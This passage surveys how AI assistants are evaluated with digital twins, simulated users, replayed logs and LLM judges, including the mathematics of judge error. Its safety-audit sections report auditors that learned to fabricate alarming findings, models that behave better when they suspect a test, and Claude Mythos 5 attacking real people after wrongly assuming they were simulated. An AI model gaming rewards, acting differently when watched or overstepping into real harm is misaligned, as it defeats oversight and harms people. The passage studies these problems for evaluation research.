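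The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues, which a language model graded, gives a further reason for caution. Of their six reward models, the smallest from the InternLM2 family had the lowest benchmark accuracy in all three subjects, at 49 to 59 per cent, but its results ranked second when it steered the assistant, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested their system on the questions from which Ma and colleagues built their benchmark. The system ranked answers written by six language models, and three other models supplied the correct ranking.

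## How well digital copies predict the people they copy

The profiles in those experiments contained only a few past choices or some chat logs, which reveal little about a person. Social scientists have tried giving language models far more information, by interviewing or surveying someone for hours and putting the results into the prompt. They then have the model answer new questions as that person would. This kind of digital copy is often called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that every such copy is incomplete, because no set of inputs fully captures a person. If copies were accurate enough, though, a developer could have them grade an assistant's responses instead of recruiting the people again.

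To test a copy, researchers withhold some of the person's answers and check whether the copy gives the same ones. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,052 American adults. Each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life, work, health and politics. They then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on Americans' attitudes and circumstances, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The team first built the copies with GPT-4o, then rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5 for a 2026 revision. The figures below come from that revision unless another model is named.

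### The human ceiling

The human ceiling for a digital copy is how often people repeat their own answers. On the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, participants repeated their answers two weeks later 79.5 per cent of the time. Researchers often divide the copy's accuracy by this self-consistency rate. If a copy matches 68 per cent of someone's answers and the person repeats 80 per cent of them, the normalised score is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

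The first version of the study by Park and colleagues reported a score of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this was a ratio of that kind, not a rate of agreement. In the worked example, the copy still gets 32 of every 100 answers wrong.

The ratio also doesn't show how well anyone could do without knowing the person. Suppose the most common answer to each question accounts for 60 per cent of all answers. Always guessing it would give a normalised score of 75 per cent. Before normalising, that guess scores 20 points below the person's own consistency, and the copy makes up 8 of those points, or 40 per cent of the gap.

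The length of the wait also affects the score. If the researchers had waited until self-consistency fell to 70 per cent, the same copy would have scored 97 per cent. Self-consistency is also not a strict upper limit. If everyone had a settled view on a yes-or-no question but reported it correctly only 89 per cent of the time, two answers from the same person would agree about 80 per cent of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a copy that always gave the settled view would match 89 per cent of answers. On whether participants had a supervisor at work, copies built with GPT-4o were right 83 per cent of the time, for a normalised score of 105 per cent.

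A second large dataset has a similar headline result. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put about 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over three rounds, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth. Copies built with GPT-4.1-mini predicted the answers to those 88 from each participant's other answers. Their accuracy was 71.7 per cent and the participants' self-consistency was 81.7 per cent, which gives a normalised score of about 88 per cent. But this accuracy measure gives partial credit for close answers on a scale, and random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, or 72 per cent after normalising.

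### Averages, spread and individuals

A set of copies can match a population's average answer, match how widely its answers vary, or predict which individuals will answer higher than others. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. In this invented example, four people rate a statement from 1 to 7, and three sets of copies predict their ratings. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by 6, the length of the scale.

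| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| Identical copies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 75% | undefined |
| Reversed copies | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 50% | −1 |
| Inflated copies | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 67% | 1 |

The identical copies have the highest accuracy, even though they match only the average and get every individual wrong. The reversed copies have the right average and spread but would mislead anyone who used them to identify who agrees with the statement. Only the inflated copies rank the four people correctly, but their average is two points too high.

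Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured all of these on questions that were new to both people and copies. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 further studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 played each copy, with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt.

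The copies' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate an estimate as the average answer of ten real people. The best copies in the study by Park and colleagues were off by 0.16 standard deviations on the General Social Survey, which by the same calculation is about as accurate as the average answer of 40 people.

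Accurate averages don't require copies of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) estimates how groups answer surveys without using interviews or individual records. On held-out questions from survey families used in its training, its estimates put about 4.5 per cent of answers in the wrong category, compared with 5.6 per cent for using the national figure. Accuracy on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in that conclusion.

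Copies do worse at reproducing how much people's answers vary. In the study by Peng and colleagues, copies' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In two extreme cases from the study by Toubia and colleagues, every copy chose the safer of two gambles on which people were divided, and 4 per cent of copies refused a risky vaccine that about 45 per cent of people refused. In the study by Park and colleagues, the answers of copies built from both interviews and survey answers varied 87 per cent as much as people's, compared with 70 per cent for copies built from demographics alone. But copies can vary nearly as much as people and still predict individuals poorly. Demographic copies built with GPT-4o had 94 per cent of the human spread but matched only 56 per cent of individual answers.

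The usual measure of how well copies tell people apart is the correlation between the copies' and the people's answers to a question. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20. If answers are normally distributed, copies with that correlation would correctly pick the higher scorer of two random people about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement can be nearly perfect even when the correlation is zero. On a question about police officers striking citizens, GPT-4o copies matched 94 per cent of participants, for a normalised score of 100 per cent, but the correlation was −0.01, so the copies' answers didn't help identify the few participants who dissented.

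Some published correlations are much higher because they measure something different. For the economic games, Park and colleagues report the correlation between one person's five choices and the copy's five choices, averaged over people. A copy can do well on this by knowing that people in general hand over more money in some games than in others. Demographic copies scored 0.56 and copies with interviews and surveys scored 0.45. When the team instead measured how well copies predicted who would give more within each game, the correlations fell to 0.04 for demographic copies and 0.11 for copies with interviews and surveys. Participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44.

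### What the rich profile adds

Two hours is a lot of someone's time, so it matters how much better this does than a model given only a line of demographics, or no information about the person. The table shows Park and colleagues' results on the General Social Survey. Its last column gives the share of the gap that each method closed between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and people's consistency with their own answers.

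| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Copy with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Copy with a self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Copy with survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Copy with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Copy with both | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
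| Same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographics barely helped predict individuals' answers, while the rich material raised accuracy by about 12 points. Removing a random 80 per cent of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. These figures are probably slightly too high because they cover only people who completed both rounds. Copies of 415 people who dropped out after the first round matched 68.3 per cent of their answers.

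Peng and colleagues found almost no such gain in accuracy:

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation | Pairs of people in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.197 | 56% |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.145 | 55% |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 | 53% |
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 | 50% |

The last column again assumes normally distributed answers. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but they raised accuracy over demographics by only 0.2 points, which is within chance. The copies' answers were closer to those of the model with no information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the opposite for copies given interviews and surveys, which agreed with the people they copied 73 per cent of the time and with the model with no information 64 per cent of the time.

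Better models don't seem to explain the disagreement. Park and colleagues found a 12-point gain over demographics with GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1 overall. Scoring explains part of the difference, because partial credit for near misses compresses all methods' scores into a narrow range.

The more important difference is probably how close the test questions were to the material in the profile. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, but when Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts, it judged that they stated or implied the answer to 41 per cent of the remaining questions. For example, someone who mentions living on disability benefits has implied the answer to a question about having a supervisor. For the economic games, Claude found a basis for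 an answer in only 5.5 per cent of cases, and the rich profile didn't help. The copies' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic copies and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time.

The questions in the study by Peng and colleagues were more like the games. As a check, Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model on up to 650 people's full profiles and answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions for other people and their actual answers stayed below 0.29, so the profiles contained only limited information about those answers. The copies told people apart about as well as a statistical model trained on about 180 people. This is useful because the copies didn't need anyone to answer the new question first.

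Both teams have published their analysis code, but outsiders can't fully repeat the main test by Park and colleagues because the interviews are private. Three members of that team founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Their paper also reports unfavourable results, including the failure on the economic games, which is a reason to take the favourable ones seriously.

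### Copies as graders of AI responses

None of these studies had participants choose between AI responses. A person may have held an opinion on gun permits for years and mentioned it in an interview, but they form a preference between two explanations of a tax form on the spot, based on details of both texts. In that respect, grading is more like the new tasks of Peng and colleagues than the General Social Survey. Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations on outcomes that involved positive or negative evaluation, and where different participants saw different material. Grading chatbot responses usually involves both. But correlations were higher than average for questions about how people interact with technology.

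The results give some support to using copies to compare systems. A test of two assistants has the same form as an experiment with two conditions, and Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both people and copies. In the four where people showed a clear effect, copies with interviews and surveys showed one in the same direction. Across all five, though, the copies' effects were typically 4.9 times too large. A panel of copies might therefore pick the assistant that most people prefer but greatly exaggerate its lead. A developer who used that lead to decide how many people to recruit for a proper test would recruit too few. Based on the interview copies' effects, those four experiments would have needed between 3 and 20 people per group, but they actually needed between 21 and 145.

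Copies' ability to predict even the direction of an effect is less certain than five published experiments suggest, because the model may have read about those experiments in training. Peng and colleagues found that copies tended to stick with a default option in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a newly designed one. In *Twin-2K-500*, the copies reversed the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it.

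Copies also know facts that many of the people they represent don't. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the copies correctly answered 54. If an assistant got that number wrong, the copies would mark it down, but many of the people they represent wouldn't notice. This makes the copies less reliable for predicting whether those people would be satisfied. The copies' attitudes to technology may also differ from people's. In the study by Peng and colleagues, copies were more accepting than people of hiring by algorithm, and they rated creative ideas lower when told that a human had produced them.

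The evidence is weakest for using a copy to decide whether a response suits one particular person. Park and colleagues achieved 73 per cent agreement, but on questions where the profile often contained a strong hint. When GPT-4o played the returning PRISM participants, it predicted their individual choices between models poorly. For groups, the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues found copies more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a panel of copies may represent some users better than others. Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to reduce the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 points, about the same as the gap in those groups' own consistency.

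Repeating the test with the same copies won't expose any of these errors. Copies built from interviews and surveys gave the same answer to a survey question in two runs 95 per cent of the time, while the people themselves repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time.

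## Comparisons with records of real use, and safety tests with simulated users

The people recorded in logs of ordinary use wanted a product or an answer for themselves, unlike the participants in most user studies. Researchers can give a simulated user the same starting point as a real one and compare what the two do.

### Predicting a shopper's next action

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used logs of 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, in which 3,526 people took 230,965 actions. At each step after the first, a language model received the text of the current page and a record of the shopper's actions so far. It then predicted the next action, which could be a click, a search or closing the window. A prediction counted as correct only if the type of action, its target and any search words exactly matched what the shopper did.

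The best model working from instructions alone, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86 per cent of the time. A small Qwen model trained on other sessions from the same logs reached 17.26 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy also depends on the data. On a second set of logs, from 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 scored 21.28 per cent and the trained Qwen model 35.14 per cent.

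A good simulator can still score low on this test. Suppose that shoppers on a page do one of four things, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. A simulator that chose among them with exactly those probabilities would match a shopper's action only 30 per cent of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A simulator that always took the most common action would match 40 per cent of the time, although it would represent the shoppers much less accurately. Some mismatches also make no difference, such as when the person searches for "running shoes men" and the model searches for "men's running shoes". Nobody measured how often shoppers would repeat their own actions, so the human ceiling is unknown here.

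Errors are more serious when they all go in the same direction. Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average and rarely used filters. The prompted models tended to stick with their first search, filter too much and buy too often. One shopper typed "tee conector", got poor results and corrected the spelling, whereas Claude clicked on one of the products. If people give up on a badly designed shop but simulated shoppers buy something anyway, the simulation will hide the bad design.

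The models were also poor at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. Lu and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.0 per cent. About 14 per cent of all sessions ended in a purchase, and if the test sessions were similar, predicting a purchase every time would have scored higher, at 24 per cent. The trained Qwen model scored 33.9 per cent. Lu and colleagues conclude that such simulators may already be useful for usability testing, but not for replacing live A/B tests, where small differences in behaviour can change the result.

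*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) comes closer to evaluating an assistant. It compares real customers of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with model copies of the same people on what they bought, how they used the assistant and how they rated it. The copies approximated the customers' behaviour but fell short of human-like reasoning and experience.

### Comparing the distribution of behaviour

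Researchers can also compare the overall mix of behaviour among simulated users with that of real users, rather than matching individual actions. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and writing from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised each user's goal, and each simulator pursued the same goals in new conversations with a Qwen assistant.

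The first step is to represent each conversation by the user's behaviour. A language model describes how the user makes requests, responds to answers, gives background and writes. It also labels the purpose of each message, such as informing or agreeing. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists.

The second step is to cluster. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups of similar behaviour. The third is to compare the share of real conversations in each group with the share of simulated ones. This invented example has three groups instead of 500:

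| Behaviour | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short commands | 50% | 10% |
| Detailed requests | 40% | 60% |
| Requests with effusive thanks | 10% | 30% |

The simulator mostly misses one common behaviour and exaggerates a rare one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence captures both errors in one number. If P(c) and Q(c) are the real and simulated shares in group c, and M(c) is the average of the two, then

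JS = ½ Σ P(c) · ln(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) · ln(Q(c)/M(c)).

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 0.69 when the two sets have no group in common. The example gives 0.11. For a baseline, Mehri and colleagues compared the real conversations with similar ones by other real users. These are some of the results:

| Users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
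| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real conversations | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Every simulator differed much more from real users than real users differed from one another. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced how people reject a solution or ask for another one, but not their terse, businesslike manner. It added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

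Many simulators were much closer to each other than to people. In 30 per cent of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, so a second simulator is often a poor check on the first. Mixing simulators that behaved differently helped a little. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for some conversations and GPT-5.4 for others reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen, so even a perfect simulator would have been responding to different answers. The baseline doesn't include this difference, since ChatGPT was the assistant on both sides of that comparison. The size of the gap also depends heavily on how the conversations are represented. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text, every simulator looked close to people, which they attribute to shared topics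 and vocabulary. The ranking of simulators is steadier, and changed little with different numbers of clusters.

A human check supports the clustering. Fifteen annotators read three descriptions, two of them from the same group, and picked the odd one out 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But they didn't read the conversations themselves, so they couldn't have noticed if the model had described one wrongly.

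*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) similarly compares sets of real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including emotion, feedback and errors. Neither method tests whether an assistant would get the same score with simulated users as with real ones.

### Simulators built from real conversations

One remedy is to train simulators on what real users write. Developers normally train a language model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM to write the user's side, using 343,951 WildChat conversations. Given the conversation so far and a summary of the user's goal, the model learned to produce the person's next message, or to end the conversation where the person had stopped.

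The result resembled people much more closely than a prompted assistant did. On a commercial detector of machine-written text, real users' opening messages had an average score of 90 per cent for being human, compared with 80 per cent for UserLM-8b, the larger version, and 3 per cent for GPT-4o. When the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked the user for help, UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 39 per cent of the time and otherwise tried to answer the question.

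Naous and colleagues then had the simulators bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks, so it isn't known which figure is more accurate. Some of the drop may come from UserLM-8b's mistakes. It conveyed about 76 per cent of the required information, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4o, and more often made up requirements, such as naming a function "rabbit".

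The evidence from other tests is mixed. UserLM-8b had the smallest gap on writing in the study by Mehri and colleagues, but it had been trained on WildChat, which also supplied the test conversations. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8b put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers into each message as people did.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports progress with a successor, UserLM-2.0. Real users revealed 56 per cent of their task in the first message and used 34 words for each part of it. Prompted assistants revealed much more at the start and then repeated themselves. Most trained simulators instead drifted off the task. Between 18.6 and 50.5 per cent of their messages revealed nothing about it, compared with 6.9 per cent of people's. UserLM-2.0 came closest to the human pattern and had conveyed 90 per cent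 of the task by the end.

Researchers can also use real conversations to instruct a simulator rather than train it. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn the histories of 7,275 WildChat users into profiles of their writing habits. The profiles describe each habit with an instruction, such as to use "hmm" when hesitating, and examples of messages in which the user did so. GPT-4o then played these users in 600 conversations, and a judge compared each conversation with the original on five dimensions. The share of matches rose from 24.2 per cent without profiles to 45.3 per cent with them.

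Both figures include technical knowledge, where the match rate was about 93 per cent with or without a profile. On the other four dimensions, the average rose from 7 to 33 per cent with a profile. That is a large gain, but GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the results. The profiles also drew on some of the conversations that the simulator had to match. In 530 of the 600 cases, Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the test conversation but kept the commands. They didn't measure how often two conversations by the same person would match, so this study also lacks a human ceiling.

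On τ-bench, giving simulated customers these profiles lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. The effect depended on which model played the customer, and on shop tasks it ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 5.7. Some failures were plausible. In one, a terse customer left out a detail and the agent cancelled four bookings instead of two. But real customers may not write to a shop the way WildChat users write to a chatbot, so the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

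A stricter test is whether simulated users react as people do to an assistant unlike the one in their training data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) studied 897 paid participants who looked for clothes with a shopping assistant. Without their knowledge, some conversations went to a deliberately bad assistant that misread their keywords and dwelt on trivia. The team built one simulator by training on conversations with the good assistant and another by retrieving similar conversations from the same data as examples. Both expressed more frustration with the bad assistant and accepted fewer of its suggestions, as people had. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account of *ConvApparel*, report that a simulator given only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. Such a simulator would understate the difference between a good assistant and a bad one.

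Training simulators on real conversations therefore makes them more lifelike, and in this case it also improved how they responded to a change of assistant. None of this work shows how lifelike a simulator must be before its scores can replace people's. Meshi and Goldman call this an open question.

### Behaviour without satisfaction

Unlike ordinary logs, ConvApparel includes participants' reports of how they felt at every turn, which they gave by going back through the conversation after each task. They were more frustrated with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfied (0.23 against 0.38). Acceptance of recommendations, which a shop could read from its logs, was 10.8 per cent lower with the bad assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that counted only acceptances could therefore have missed a fault that its customers noticed.

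An LLM judge read the same conversations and estimated the users' feelings. So did people who had not taken part:

| Who is compared | Kendall's tau, satisfaction | Kendall's tau, frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and user | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Outside raters and user | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Judge and outside raters | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The judge agreed fairly well with the outside raters, but neither agreed much with the users. Validating the judge against outside raters alone would therefore have made it look more reliable than it was. On average, the judge correctly rated the good assistant as more satisfying, but it exaggerated the difference. Meshi and colleagues therefore rely on it for averages and advise caution about its ratings of single conversations.

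Even success is hard to judge from logs. Someone who leaves after one answer may have found what they wanted or given up. People may ask again because the first answer was bad or because it was interesting. Logs also cover only people who chose to use the product and kept using it. The Amazon data came from a small group who had opted into a test feature and agreed to data collection. WildChat's users seem to be disproportionately young and educated, but few state their age, and a model's guesses based on their conversations were right in 30 of 54 cases.

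These gaps matter most for claims about how well an assistant suits its users. If an assistant drives older users away in their first week, later logs will come mostly from people it suits, and a simulator trained on those logs will imitate the people who stayed.

### Safety audits with a simulated user

Developers also use simulated users to look for dangerous behaviour. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes how these audits work. A language model, the auditor, receives a scenario and tools for probing the model under test. The auditor holds a multi-turn conversation with that model to try to elicit behaviour such as deception, and a judge then scores the transcript. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, supplies the probing tools and a library of scenarios. An auditor might, for example, play a manager who asks the model to hide a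 safety fault from a customer.

Such an audit uses models in place of people in both the conversation and the grading. Human readers can check the grading by scoring the same transcripts. Lies are easier to judge well this way than user satisfaction, because a lie is often visible in the text and a user's frustration may not be. Agreement between the readers and the judge would still show only that the judge had graded the transcripts correctly, not that the tested model would have lied to a real manager.

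Rosu and Wang instead planted a hidden behaviour in the model under test so that they knew the correct finding. They trained auditors with reinforcement learning, first rewarding them with a score derived from Petri for how concerning the transcript looked. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings. Rewarding them for detecting the planted behaviour also failed, because they learned to announce conclusions they had not established. Asking a judge to compare two audits of the same model worked better, provided that training also included models with nothing to find. Both failures are examples of the overoptimisation seen with reward models, and here a false alarm could delay the release of a safe system.

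An audit that finds no bad behaviour is weak evidence that a model is safe. Rosu and Wang cite a test in which auditing systems used by developers largely failed against models trained to resist them. Because auditors deliberately look for bad behaviour, the share of audits that find it does not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Comparisons between two models in the same scenarios are easier to defend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Petri for such a comparison. AI agents had developed training methods that reduced failures such as deception on standard safety tests, and the improved models also behaved better in Petri's longer conversations. This check was separate from the tests the agents had optimised for, although no human user took part in it.

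### Models that notice the test

Comparisons of this kind rely on each model behaving in the audit as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises the user as artificial may behave differently, and simulated conversations contain many cues that could give this away. In ConvApparel, a trained classifier distinguished simulated conversations from human ones with 99 per cent accuracy, and a simple program using only words and pairs of words reached 92 per cent. Rosu and Wang also note that automated audits are often unrealistic.

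Tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic has measured how often its models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, whose internal workings Anthropic examined during audits. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32 per cent. cheema points out that Anthropic's account does not make clear the direction or the size of the effect on behaviour.

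A small experiment gives some idea of how large it could be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

| Model | Took the shortcut, no warning | Took the shortcut, told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
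| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about three-fifths as often as the older one without the line, and about an eighth as often with it. An audit that only the newer model recognised as a test could therefore exaggerate its improvement. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one unusual task with no simulated user. It also shows the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of a model suspecting one on its own.

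Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

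### Replaying real conversations

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by taking the user's words from a log. A tester cuts a recorded conversation just before one of the assistant's replies, has the new model write that reply instead, and grades the result. Lu and colleagues used the same design for shoppers, giving the model the real history at every step so that its mistakes could not accumulate. In a safety test, logged requests would have the typos, missing details and abrupt tone that simulated users tend to lack.

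Replaying logged conversations removes the need for an artificial user, but the judge is still artificial, and the test misses whatever the log leaves out. Serious misbehaviour may also be too rare to find this way. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, replaying 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it at least once. An auditor can instead set up the dangerous situation directly. Removing personal details from the log to protect privacy may also leave traces of editing that the model could recognise.

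Replay also works for only one reply at a time. Suppose the original assistant recommended a train and the user answered, "That one leaves too early." If the new model recommends a bus, the recorded answer no longer makes sense. To continue, the tester needs a person or another simulated user.

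## The mathematics of judge error and its correction

If people grade some of the same answers as an LLM judge, a tester can estimate the judge's error and correct the score for it. The theory is simplest for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is acceptable or better than a rival's.

### Sensitivity, specificity and judge bias

A judge can accept an answer that people reject, or reject one that people accept. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of the answers acceptable to people that it also accepts. Its specificity, q0, is the share of the answers people reject that it also rejects. If people would accept a share t of a system's answers, the judge's expected score for that system is

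q1 · t + (1 − q0) · (1 − t) = (q0 + q1 − 1) · t + (1 − q0).

Suppose q1 is 0.9, q0 is 0.7, and people would accept 500 of a system's 1,000 answers. The judge accepts 450 of those 500 and 150 of the other 500, so a true score of 0.50 reads as 0.60. Subtracting the true score from the judge's score gives the judge bias:

judge bias = (1 − q0) · (1 − t) − (1 − q1) · t.

The first term is the share of answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share that it wrongly rejects. A better system produces fewer bad answers to wrongly accept and more good ones to wrongly reject, so the bias changes with the system's quality even if the judge's error rates stay the same. This judge overstates true scores below 0.75 and understates those above it.

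The factor q0 + q1 − 1 is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. With J at 0.6, a true gap of 10 points between two systems shrinks to 6. The order of the systems survives as long as J is positive and the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. If the rates differ, the order can reverse:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
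| True score | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 85% |
| Expected judge score | 0.600 | 0.535 |

System B is better, and the judge grades its answers correctly more often, but B scores 6.5 points lower than System A because the judge too often accepts A's bad answers. Self-preference or a bias towards long answers could produce such a difference.

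A judge's error rates also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) held the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the prompt's worked examples. A skew towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one test of questions about videos and by 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. An equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. A tester who edits the prompt therefore has to estimate the error rates again.

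### Why high agreement guarantees neither level nor ranking

The agreement rate is t · q1 + (1 − t) · q0. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show why a high agreement rate gives little protection against bias. At 90 per cent agreement, the judge makes 10 errors in every 100 verdicts. All 10 may go the same way, so the bias can be anywhere from −10 to +10 percentage points.

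Suppose people accept 60 per cent of one system's answers and 75 per cent of another's, and the judge agrees with people 90 per cent of the time on both. If all its errors are wrong acceptances on the first system and wrong rejections on the second, it scores them at 70 and 65 per cent, reversing their order. In general, an agreement rate of r guarantees the correct order only when the systems' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). To be sure of correctly ranking two systems that are 2 points apart, a tester would need agreement above 99 per cent on each.

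That is the worst case, and a much less accurate judge can still rank systems well if its errors are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct label 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. Its scores almost perfectly preserved the ranking of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The danger is greatest when the systems are better than the judge. Take 100 questions with two possible answers each, and let the judge's own answers serve as the key. The judge is right on 80. System A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and system B on the same 80 and 15 more. A matches the key on the 80 and also on the 15 questions that it and the judge both get wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. It scores 95. B shares only 5 errors with the judge and scores 85. A perfect system would score 80. Whenever the systems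 are right on everything the judge gets right, the score is

judge's accuracy + 1 − system's accuracy,

so the ranking is exactly backwards. The judge marks every improvement on its own answers as a mistake.

Real systems are seldom better than the judge on every question, and when a question has more than two options, two wrong answers can differ. When Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79 per cent of MMLU, the order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. The same risk applies to labels like PReF's, which GPT-4o-mini supplied, because a method that predicted the real people better than GPT-4o-mini did would lose marks for it.

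### Inverting the formula

If the error rates are known, a tester can solve the formula for the true score. Writing p for the judge's score, the result is

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

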